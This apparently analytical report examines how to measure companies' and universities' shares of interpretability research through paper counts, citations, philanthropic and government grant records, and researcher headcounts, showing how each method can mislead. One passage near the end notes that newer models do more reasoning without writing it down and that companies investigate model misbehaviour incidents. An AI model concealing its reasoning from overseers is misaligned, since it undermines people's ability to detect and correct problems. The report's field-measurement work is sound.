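The dataset is of limited use for counting interpretability papers. Each safety paper goes into one of eight categories, including "interpretability and transparency". That category covers methods for explaining a model's behaviour and work meant to increase trust in it, so it is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The counts by category appear only in the paper's charts, not its tables. The charts round the numbers and leave out the number for any institution with fewer than ten fractional papers in a category, so a small company team could produce nine papers' worth of interpretability research without a number appearing on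 the chart.

The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, links to the code needed to reproduce the study. Someone who wanted exact interpretability totals for each institution could start there. According to the summary, a reader, Changbai Li of Oregon State University, found an error in the first version. Both of these studies needed a correction soon after publication, so anyone basing an argument on a difference of a few percentage points has good reason to check the underlying list of papers first.

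According to the summary, 96% of the companies' safety output stops at concerns that arise before a product's release, "such as alignment, benchmarking, and interpretability". In the full paper, that figure is the share of the companies' 1,527 fractional papers on generative AI that didn't match a search for keywords related to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. The search matched 67 papers, or 4%. Most of the other 96% is not safety research of any kind, so the figure could easily mislead readers about how much companies favour interpretability.

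### What six universities leave out

The six universities do not represent academia as a whole. The researchers chose them because they contribute so much to the field. All six are American, and the list leaves out most US universities, but the five companies include several of the largest developers of AI models. The comparison therefore covers a much larger part of company research than of university research, which inflates the companies' share.

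The effect could be large. If all other universities together published three times as many safety papers as these six, the academic total would rise from 438 to 1,752, and the five companies' share would fall from 37% to 13%. Adding the missing companies would raise the share again, though probably by less. The true multiple is unknown, so 37% is best read as the companies' share of safety papers from these eleven prominent institutions.

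The choice of universities also affects how academic a particular agenda looks, which can depend on where a handful of professors work. If an agenda's main group is at a university in Montreal or Oxford, the study would count that group's papers only when they had a co-author from one of the eleven institutions, and would credit only that co-author's fraction.

### Conference papers by lead organisation

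The AI Safety Research Tracker avoids this problem by starting from every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, whoever wrote it. To find the organisations involved in the papers it classes as AI safety, its makers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each name as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and selected the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

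A company counts as the lead only if its own authors led the paper, so a single Google DeepMind researcher among university authors is not enough. By this rule, MATS led the most papers with 48, followed by the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

Counting every affiliation changes the ranking, putting Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind led only 39% of its 107 papers. The other 65 had a different lead organisation or none that the tracker could identify. The tracker's makers attribute the gap to how often lab researchers co-author and mentor work led by others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, however, found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and six universities it studied. Both findings can be true if the labs' partners are mostly fellows and researchers at other institutions.

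The lead-organisation ranking also slightly favours organisations that are not companies. Its makers say they deliberately made their classifier more lenient with them. It credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Mila's four-paper lead over Google DeepMind therefore means very little.

Only about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a verified link to any organisation or funder on the list. The other 1,700 or so also have authors with employers, but the list covers safety organisations and so leaves out most universities. As the field grew, the proportion of papers with a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The established organisations published more over that period, but researchers outside the list increased their output faster.

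The people who did the analysis call it a lower bound and estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations with organisations on the list. For example, it can miss a fellowship mentioned deep in an appendix.

All of these numbers cover safety research as a whole. The tracker's published results list the number of papers by subject and, separately, by organisation, but not the number of interpretability papers by organisation. The underlying files are public, so another researcher could combine the two classifications.

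### Comparing papers with citations

Companies have a much larger share of citations than of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that the five companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers by fractional count but received 60% of the citations. Their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind had also published more papers than any of them.

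| | Fractional papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

These numbers cover all generative AI research. After adjustment for subject, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%, so working on popular subjects doesn't fully explain the companies' advantage.

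However, citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. The dataset has no citation data for one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's citations by 73% but its number of papers by less than 2%.

Average citation counts can depend on one company. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google had written nearly one in seven of the company papers in the dataset and had received more than 74,000 citations. Without Google, the average for company papers fell by more than half, to about 41 citations. The median for the remaining papers was only five, so a small number of highly cited papers pulled up the average.

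In the newer data, by contrast, removing Google DeepMind raises the companies' average from 78 citations to 90, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have fewer papers but more citations per paper. The companies' share of all citations still drops from 60% to 39%. A claim that companies dominate research by influence should therefore name the companies and be tested by removing the largest one.

Paper counts are usually better than citation counts for judging whether an agenda is neglected, because a citation shows that somebody used a result but is weak evidence of how much effort produced it. One widely read company paper can bring an agenda thousands of citations even if only three people work on it. Citations also take years to build up, so citation counts can make new agendas look more neglected than they are. They are more useful for judging whether company research influences other researchers'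 work. If most papers in an agenda cite the same company team, the agenda may depend on that team far more than the team's share of papers suggests.

### The companies' share of interpretability

The tracker doesn't break down interpretability papers by organisation, but its totals can be used to estimate the labs' maximum share. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear a combined 232 times on safety papers of all kinds, or about 258 times after adding a ninth to allow for the missed affiliations. The tracker has 657 interpretability papers, so the labs appear on at most about 39% of them. This upper limit assumes that all the labs' safety papers are about interpretability and that no two labs wrote one together.

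The real figure must be lower, because the labs also publish on alignment training, red-teaming and other subjects. If interpretability made up 28% of their safety papers, as it does of everyone's, the labs would appear on roughly 70 of the 657, or 11%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because Anthropic's output has focused on interpretability more than most.

Only a large amount of work published outside conferences could change the result. If the three labs had published another 100 interpretability papers only on their own websites, and nobody else had published any outside these conferences, the upper limit would rise from 39% to 47%. Delaney and colleagues, who included papers on company websites, found 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability from the three labs in 31 months.

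The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that most interpretability papers at the main machine-learning conferences have no author from these three frontier labs, even under the any-author rule, which credits them with the most papers. This holds for the tracker's definition of interpretability, which leaves out much of explainable AI. It doesn't extend to companies in general, because the limit excludes Microsoft, Meta and every other firm. The remaining papers also can't all be credited to universities, since nonprofits and independent researchers write some of them.

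### The problem of small agendas

These methods are unreliable for a single agenda, where a few papers and people determine the result. Suppose an agenda has eight papers. Company researchers wrote two on their own, and university researchers wrote another two. Fellows led the other four, each of which had four authors, including one company mentor.

Suppose the fellow who led two of those papers joins the company before they are published and lists it as her only affiliation. The same people still did the same research.

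| Rule | Company share | Company share after the fellow's move |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 25% | 50% |
| Any author | 75% | 75% |
| Fractional | 38% | 44% |
| Lead organisation | 25% | 25% |

Both figures accurately describe the same eight papers, but 25% could be cited to argue that companies ignore the agenda and 75% to argue the opposite. The lead-organisation figure stays at 25% only if the person deciding which organisation led each paper continues to credit the fellowship programme.

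Sorting errors can distort the company's share of a small agenda as well as the agenda's total. If two of the eight papers belong to another agenda, and they are the two that the company wrote alone, the company's first-author share before the move drops from 25% to zero.

The three datasets in this section have no separate results for sparse autoencoders, developmental interpretability or any other individual agenda, so a claim about companies' share of the papers on one agenda needs a new count. Because a single agenda has so few papers, the researcher can ask the authors where they worked during the project, who employed them and what each person did, and publish the answers beside the list of papers.

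## Reading grant records for spending on interpretability

Grant records come closer than paper counts to measuring what researchers outside companies have to spend. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, does not publish a total for interpretability, so estimating it means adding up individual grants. Much of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from interpretability grants that also fund other work.

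### What a grant record contains

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its older records still use that name. Each entry in the Open Philanthropy database has a title, a recipient, a focus area, an amount and a date. A separate page usually describes the grant's purpose in a sentence or two. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* describes a September 2023 grant of $116,072 that paid for a postdoctoral position in the laboratory of David Bau, a professor who studies the internals of language models.

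The database has no field for research agenda. The closest is the focus area, but "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" covers policy work as well as technical research. Building a total for interpretability therefore takes four steps:

1. Choose the funders and years to cover.
2. Read each grant's description and decide how much of the money is for interpretability.
3. Spread awards that last several years over those years.
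4. Remove money that appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

A count of only Coefficient Giving's grants would miss a growing share of the money, even if it tagged every grant correctly. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million of the roughly $550 million in AI safety grants from the main philanthropic funders in 2025, according to rough estimates based on public information. Its estimated share falls in 2026, to $1 billion out of about $1.8 billion, because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may each give hundreds of millions of dollars.

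The database is also incomplete. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. The database generally leaves out money that staff direct on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the funding. Those other donors supplied about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion for all causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

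### Tagging grants by subject

Some grants are easy to tag. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models, and renewed its support in 2024 with another two-year grant of $1,095,017. Both grants belong entirely under interpretability.

Other grants combine research with teaching. Open Philanthropy gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger to conduct interpretability research, create course materials and run a mentorship programme. The whole grant supports interpretability, but an analyst comparing grants with papers would need to know how much of it pays for research.

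A keyword search can miss relevant grants, such as two to an organisation called Timaeus that totalled $1,557,000. According to the database's short summary, Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to study the role of training data and model architecture. This is close to the question studied in developmental interpretability, but the word "interpretability" doesn't appear in the summary. The grants were for operating expenses, so an analyst who excluded all general support would also miss them. The missing sum would be almost as large as the three grants to Bau's group combined ($1.77 million), and all of it would be for one small research agenda.

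Filtering by focus area also causes errors. *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which republishes grant records, describes a grant for an online course. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building rather than AI risk, so a filter for AI risk would miss it.

Sometimes one record covers many recipients. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $14,459,002 for April 2022 and names 24 recipients, grouped by research direction, but doesn't list individual amounts. The group that includes Bau has six recipients, so an equal split among all 24 would put $3.6 million under interpretability, twice the total of the three separate grants to Northeastern. The real amount could be very different, since a large laboratory may have received many times as much as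 a person working alone.

The same record later changed. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $16,604,737, which is 15% more, but the award date is still April 2022. This version labels Bau's group "Interpretability" and adds at least two people to it. Analysts who copied the record at different times could therefore report different totals for the same month.

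One of the added names is Surya Ganguli of Stanford University, who has since received a grant that shows the problem with tagging by recipient. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the newer grant, to Ganguli and his colleague Eva Silverstein. It supports work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, to make the results of training more predictable. That overlaps with developmental interpretability but isn't clearly an attempt to explain how a model works. Anyone tagging grants from a list of known interpretability researchers would include this one automatically, even though someone who read the description might leave it out.

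### How general support changes the total

General support for organisations that work on several subjects is much harder to assign to interpretability. Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $3,382,029 to the fellowship programme MATS, which covers alignment, interpretability and governance. The record does not show how much of the money was for each subject.

Grants to research nonprofits raise the same problem on a larger scale. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* describes a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from September 2025 to pay for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs.

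Suppose an analyst starts with four grants that are clearly for interpretability, the three to Northeastern and the one to Geiger's group. They total $2.5 million. The analyst then adds a fixed share of general support as interpretability spending.

| Share of general support assigned to interpretability | Total with MATS | Total with MATS and FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
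| 10% | $2.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 28% | $3.5 million | $11.5 million |
| 50% | $4.2 million | $18.5 million |
| 100% | $5.9 million | $34.6 million |

Assigning 10% of both organisations' support to interpretability more than doubles the total, and assigning 28%, which is interpretability's share of safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, more than quadruples it. The table shows how much the total depends on the share assigned. It does not estimate annual spending, because the grants come from different years.

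The share of general support spent on interpretability varies by organisation. For MATS, the analyst could count the fellows in each cohort who worked on interpretability. For a research nonprofit, asking staff how they divided their time would be better. Without that information, the analyst can report a range, from only the grants clearly labelled as interpretability to those grants plus all general support. A claim of neglect is much stronger if it holds even at the top of the range.

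Recent grants make these choices more important. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Assigning 10% of that grant to interpretability would add $16 million, more than six times the four labelled grants combined.

### Multi-year awards and double counting

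A database entry normally gives the date of the award, but the recipient may spend the money over several years. The next table shows the three grants to Bau's group by year of award and by estimated year of spending. The third column assumes that the group spent half of each two-year grant in the year of the award and half in the following year, and all of the postdoctoral grant in 2023.

| Year | Counted by award date | Spread over the grant period |
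|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $562,000 | $281,000 |
| 2023 | $116,000 | $397,000 |
| 2024 | $1,095,000 | $548,000 |
| 2025 | $0 | $548,000 |

Funding counted by award date falls by 79% in 2023, rises more than ninefold in 2024 and then drops to zero. The same funding rises for two years and then holds steady when it is spread over the grant periods. Someone looking for signs of neglect could easily mistake the award-date pattern for a loss of interest.

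Totals for the whole field have the same problem. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its recent commitments include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, which will spend part of that money after 2026.

Double counting happens when funders give to other funders. Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million in 2023 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects. That year the fund made grants worth $6.67 million. Adding up both organisations' grants would count the $3.1 million twice. The usual solution is to count only what reached the final recipients, but this works only if the second funder publishes its grants.

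Government and philanthropic funding figures can also overlap. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have kept separate databases, which Berger describes as almost totally redundant, so combining them would count most grants twice.

### The share that goes to interpretability

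According to an October 2024 analysis, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking. That left about $9 million for all other technical subjects, including interpretability.

Berger later gave full-year figures of roughly $50 million for technical safety research and roughly $25 million for benchmarks of what language-model agents can do. If both figures cover the same set of grants, benchmarks received about half of the money rather than 68%, and interpretability received at most the remaining $25 million. The earlier analysis covered only part of the year and used an incomplete database, either of which could explain its lower total.

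Coefficient Giving's spending has since grown so much that the 2024 breakdown is now mainly of historical interest.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | Not published |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

If interpretability received $20 million in 2025, that would be 13% of technical safety funding (the first row) but only 6% of the broader category (the second row). Comparing its share of the first row in one year with its share of the second in a later year would therefore make its share appear to fall sharply.

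The $400 million estimate for 2025 is the sum of 226 grants in the public records of two Coefficient Giving funds. According to Coefficient Giving, its technical safety giving alone involved more than 200 grants that year. If the public records included all of them, at most about 25 of the 226 grants would be for other work, and those would average almost $10 million each. It seems more likely that many smaller grants are missing from the public records.

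None of these sources gives interpretability's current share. Because total funding grew so much, funding for interpretability could have risen substantially even if its share fell. A drop from 20% of technical safety funding in 2024 to 10% in 2025 would still mean an increase from $9 million to $16 million. A 30% share in 2025 would be $47 million, slightly more than the funder's entire technical safety spending in 2024.

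Coefficient Giving is in a good position to settle the question. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical safety proposals, divides the field into 21 research areas, with a star for its favourites and a dagger for those with a high bar for funding. If Coefficient Giving published the amount it awarded in each area, outsiders would no longer have to guess each grant's area from a one-sentence description. They would still have to decide how to assign general support grants, but they could ask the funder what it expected the money to pay for.

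### Money outside philanthropic records

Government funding can exceed philanthropic support even for a group that philanthropists favour. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform for examining the internal computations of large language models. Bau is the principal investigator, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The grant is about five times the combined value of his group's three grants from Open Philanthropy. Not all of it counts as the group's research budget, because the platform serves researchers across the US, but a total limited to philanthropy would leave out the whole grant.

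Other public programmes fund interpretability alongside many other subjects. The UK's Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for applicants, lists interpretability as one of at least eleven research priorities, along with economic theory, cryptography and cognitive science. UK AISI has published the list of projects it funded, so an analyst could tag each one by subject. To avoid counting the same money twice, the analyst would then need to leave the companies' and philanthropists' contributions out of any separate count of their giving.

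University budgets are harder to trace. A university may pay a professor's salary from its general funds and a doctoral student's stipend from a grant for AI research of any kind. In 2022, for example, the UK's main public research funder announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, in subjects from health and agriculture to trustworthy AI. A student at one of these centres could spend four years on interpretability without the word appearing in any grant record. To estimate this spending, one would have to find the students and professors who work on interpretability and then work out what they cost.

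Companies also fund outside researchers. OpenAI announced $10 million in safety grants in December 2023 and named interpretability as one of the subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. The projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include tests of AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to cause large-scale harm. Most databases of philanthropic grants leave out both programmes.

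The largest gap in grant records is probably companies' spending on their own staff. Coefficient Giving notes that people working on safety at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. A hypothetical team of 20 interpretability researchers who cost $2 million each would cost $40 million a year before compute, about 16 times the total value of the four labelled grants in the earlier example, which cover several years. The company would not get 16 times as much research, because part of the difference is higher pay. But one such team could still reverse a conclusion about who pays for most interpretability research.

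Investors also fund interpretability work. Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, raises capital by selling shares, so its funding appears in announcements of investment rounds and not in grant databases. A start-up may spend this money over several years and use much of it for sales, product engineering and administration. Counting a whole round as one year's interpretability spending would therefore exaggerate the total, but leaving it out would suggest that private investors had contributed nothing.

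### Funders named in acknowledgments

Another way to trace funding is to check the acknowledgments in published papers. The AI Safety Research Tracker found Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 120 safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, in 8.

Papers at the three conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder, but these counts don't measure how much it spent. Rough estimates of grants up to about 2023 put its AI safety funding at about 34 times that of the Long-Term Future Fund, while it had 12 times as many acknowledgments. This may be partly because the smaller fund supports individuals, for whom a few thousand dollars can make a paper possible, while a large grant may pay for policy work, training or an office.

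Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of the tracker's safety papers, but its money probably contributed to more, because a fellow may thank MATS without naming MATS's funder. Grants that led only to software, blog posts or rejected papers do not appear in the tracker.

Acknowledgments are especially poor evidence of company funding because company researchers rarely thank their employer for their salary. A small research agenda might have only one or two acknowledgments, so one group's habits would determine the result.

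### Proposals that funders turn down

An agenda can receive little money because few people want to work on it, or because many do but can't get funding. Grant databases list only successful applications, so they can't be used to tell which is the case. Strong proposals rejected for lack of money would be more direct evidence of a shortage than a small grant total.

The Alignment Project has published unusually detailed numbers on its applications. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, which is fewer than 8% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. The other 41 passed the first assessment, so they are the best candidates for good work that went unfunded. The announcement gives no reason for their rejection, but the project planned another round for the following summer, so it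 may have had money left and rejected them on quality.

Success rates elsewhere vary widely. The Long-Term Future Fund approved 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. The Frontier Model Forum chose its second group of grantees from over 100 proposals. MATS admits 4% to 7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving, but this measures competition for training places rather than the number of fundable research projects. None of these figures covers interpretability separately.

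A low success rate can also result from an easy application process. For its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving asked for only a 300-word expression of interest and encouraged people to submit one even if they weren't sure their project fitted. This attracts more speculative applications, so more rejections would not necessarily mean that fewer good projects received funding.

Funders' explanations suggest that money is often not the main limit. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million and had substantially more available if applications were good enough. Berger blamed the slow spending in 2024 on difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it expected to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. It said that staff time was the main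 limit on its impact and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

There is also evidence that money is short. Coefficient Giving wrote in March 2026 that funding fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas, which include global health and animal welfare as well as AI. It also concluded that by early 2025 funding and talent had replaced a lack of useful research paradigms as the main obstacles to technical safety research. These statements can be consistent with the later emphasis on staff time, because a funder may have enough money for its current plans but too few people to assess everything worth supporting.

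The reason for a rejection affects what a donor should do. If Coefficient Giving turns down a good interpretability project because nobody has time to assess it, more money for Coefficient Giving may not help. A donor who can assess the project independently could still do a lot of good by funding it.

Readers would need to know how many proposals reviewers judged good enough to fund before using rejections as evidence about an agenda. In a hypothetical case, a funder receives proposals in two interpretability agendas.

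| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 40 | 20 |
| Judged good enough to fund | 5 | 16 |
| Funded | 4 | 10 |
| Success rate | 10% | 50% |
| Good proposals left unfunded | 1 | 6 |

A high rejection rate can make an agenda look short of money even when few good proposals go unfunded. Agenda A's funder rejected 90% of applicants, but only one of the rejected proposals was good. Agenda B has a much higher success rate but six good proposals without funding. A useful record would also include the amount requested, the reason for rejection and whether another funder later supported the project. Without that last item, the same proposal could count as unfunded at several organisations.

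Even complete records would miss projects that nobody proposed. Researchers who see a dagger beside their subject in a call for proposals may apply to work on something else, or not apply at all. The agenda would then have few rejected proposals because researchers expected rejection. To detect this, one could ask researchers what they would work on with unrestricted funding and compare their answers with the proposals they submitted.

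## Counting the researchers

Grant records leave out the salaries that companies pay their own staff. A headcount can include researchers regardless of who employs them, but the available headcounts rely heavily on outsiders' guesses.

### Making a headcount

A headcount usually takes four steps:

1. List the organisations that do the research.
2. Count the relevant people at each one, using staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and the names on its papers.
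3. Ask people who work there to correct the number.
4. Convert part-time work to FTEs.

A professor who spends two days of a five-day week on interpretability adds 0.4 full-time equivalents (FTE) to the count. A fellow who works on it full-time for 12 weeks adds about 0.23 FTE for the year. An engineer who divides her time equally among three teams adds a third of an FTE to each team's count.

Asking insiders can change a headcount a lot. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated how many people work on AI safety and listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, with 25 full-time equivalents for governance and other non-technical work. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to governing the most powerful AI systems, which would reduce the number to about six.

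### McAleese's estimates

McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety. His 2025 estimate was about 600, at roughly 70 organisations. He found the organisations with the help of an AI search tool. For each one, he looked at the staff page on its website, LinkedIn and recent research. He described the resulting number as an intuitive guess.

He put each organisation in one category, and interpretability was among the three largest. Its ten organisations have 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the total.

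| Organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |

Assigning each organisation to a single category distorts the companies' numbers. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability researchers, although the company has many other safety teams. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are counted under miscellaneous research and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety, so their interpretability teams add nothing to the 122. These errors could roughly cancel out in the total, but the table would still be wrong about which companies employ the researchers. If half of Anthropic's 40 and a third of the other two companies' 45 worked on interpretability, the three companies would have 35 interpretability FTEs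 instead of 40.

For large companies, McAleese used published research agendas and results to try to count the teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this could miss many employees who work on safety only sometimes. Some readers found his company numbers surprisingly low, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

Another reader, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who do AI safety research. Many academics do such research without using the label. The count also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other work, but the reader expected this to matter less than the missing academics. McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations' staff as a proxy for the field.

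The list also included the research organisation Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese said he would remove the duplicate.

### Revised figures for earlier years

McAleese's 2025 version also raised his estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016, from fewer than 50 in his 2022 work to more than 100. He had found more organisations and changed how he estimated their earlier size. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its current size since it was founded, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010.

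One reader who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the new data. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

These changes make it hard to measure growth. McAleese's model has technical FTEs growing by 21% a year, but inflated numbers for early years make growth look slower than it was. His estimates rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, which implies 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from organisations he missed the first time. Neither rate is a good basis for deciding whether an interpretability agenda has grown more slowly than the rest of the field.

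If each revision finds people the last count missed, the current count is probably missing people too. One reader used this reasoning to suggest that the true number was 50% to 100% higher than the 2025 estimate, or between 900 and 1,200. This is speculative, but undercounting researchers, like undercounting papers, makes a field look more neglected than it is.

### Staff numbers by agenda

Comparing agendas requires a count of people by the work they do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025, estimates how many people work on each of 14 lines of interpretability research. This table shows the estimates for nine of them, with the number of papers and posts the review lists for each.

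| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 | 11 |
| Steering a model's internal activity | 20–100 | 15 |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | 30–60 | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Developmental interpretability and learning dynamics | 10–50 | 14 |
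| Geometry of internal representations | 10–50 | 13 |
| Matching networks to simpler causal models | 10–30 | 3 |

These are rough guesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and asked 50 safety researchers to quickly check the areas they knew best. Its methodology covers how it collected papers but not how it estimated FTEs.

If both ranges are right, reverse engineering has between 2 and 20 times as many people as developmental interpretability. The comparison with sparse coding is less certain, because developmental interpretability could have a tenth as many people as sparse coding, or both could have 50.

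Sparse coding has almost 15 times as many listed papers and posts as pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems. But the FTE estimates suggest that sparse coding has at most about three times as many people, and possibly fewer. Part of the difference between these ratios may come from how the review sorted papers that fit several headings.

The 14 estimates add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, three to eight times McAleese's total for interpretability. This sum counts many people more than once because the review allows one person to appear under several agendas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appears under five, and the same ten names appear under both pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability". Getting a total for the field would require dividing each person's time among the agendas so that nobody counts as more than one FTE.

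The review also lists funders, but a company's absence from those lists is weak evidence that it ignores an agenda. For developmental interpretability, the review lists three philanthropic funders and no companies, but it leaves out Open Philanthropy, which has funded Timaeus. For research that traces behaviour to training data, it lists only academic groups as funders, yet the first researcher it lists is Roger Grosse, whom it also lists under Anthropic.

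### The size of company teams

Arb Research gives an upper limit for safety staff as a share of each company's workforce: 5% at Anthropic, 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2% at Meta and 1% at xAI. Converting these percentages to headcounts requires a dated employee count for each company. According to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, so 5% would be about 115 people. But the company had more than doubled in size within months. If it had 1,150 employees when Arb Research made its estimate, the limit would be about 58.

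Both numbers are above McAleese's 40, so the two sources don't contradict each other. A small share of a company can still be a large share of a field. For example, a safety staff of 115 would be almost as large as McAleese's entire interpretability category.

The share covers every kind of safety work. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including one for interpretability, and also lists interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not break down the companies' safety staff by team.

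Goodfire's figure of 29 FTEs has the same problem as its investment rounds, because some of its staff may build and sell products. Counting every employee would overstate its research effort, while counting only people who write papers would leave out the engineers who make the research possible. A useful headcount from any of these companies would give a date and separate researchers from engineers and other staff.

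Even an exact team size would not show how many people work on each agenda, because a team can change direction without hiring or losing anyone. Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction during 2026, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but by December it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

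Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehaved in particular incidents, and the team has put significant effort into these investigations.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. Arb Research's estimate of 100 to 200 FTEs for reverse engineering predates most of Anthropic's shift, so the number may have fallen even if both companies now employ more interpretability researchers. The investigations also complicate the count, because an employee who uses interpretability tools to explain one incident is doing interpretability work but may not advance any research agenda.

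### University groups and doctoral students

McAleese's interpretability category has two university groups, led by Bau at Northeastern and Tegmark at MIT. Together they have 17 FTEs, or 14% of the category. This is almost certainly too low for universities as a whole. Arb Research's lists include Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, Christopher Potts of Stanford and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, and McAleese has no separate entries for their groups.

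Other evidence points the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists a university affiliation for 31% of its authors, more than twice the academic share of McAleese's category, although they aren't a representative sample. Seventeen full-time academics could hardly have written most of the university papers among the 160 that ACL and EMNLP accepted in their interpretability track in 2023.

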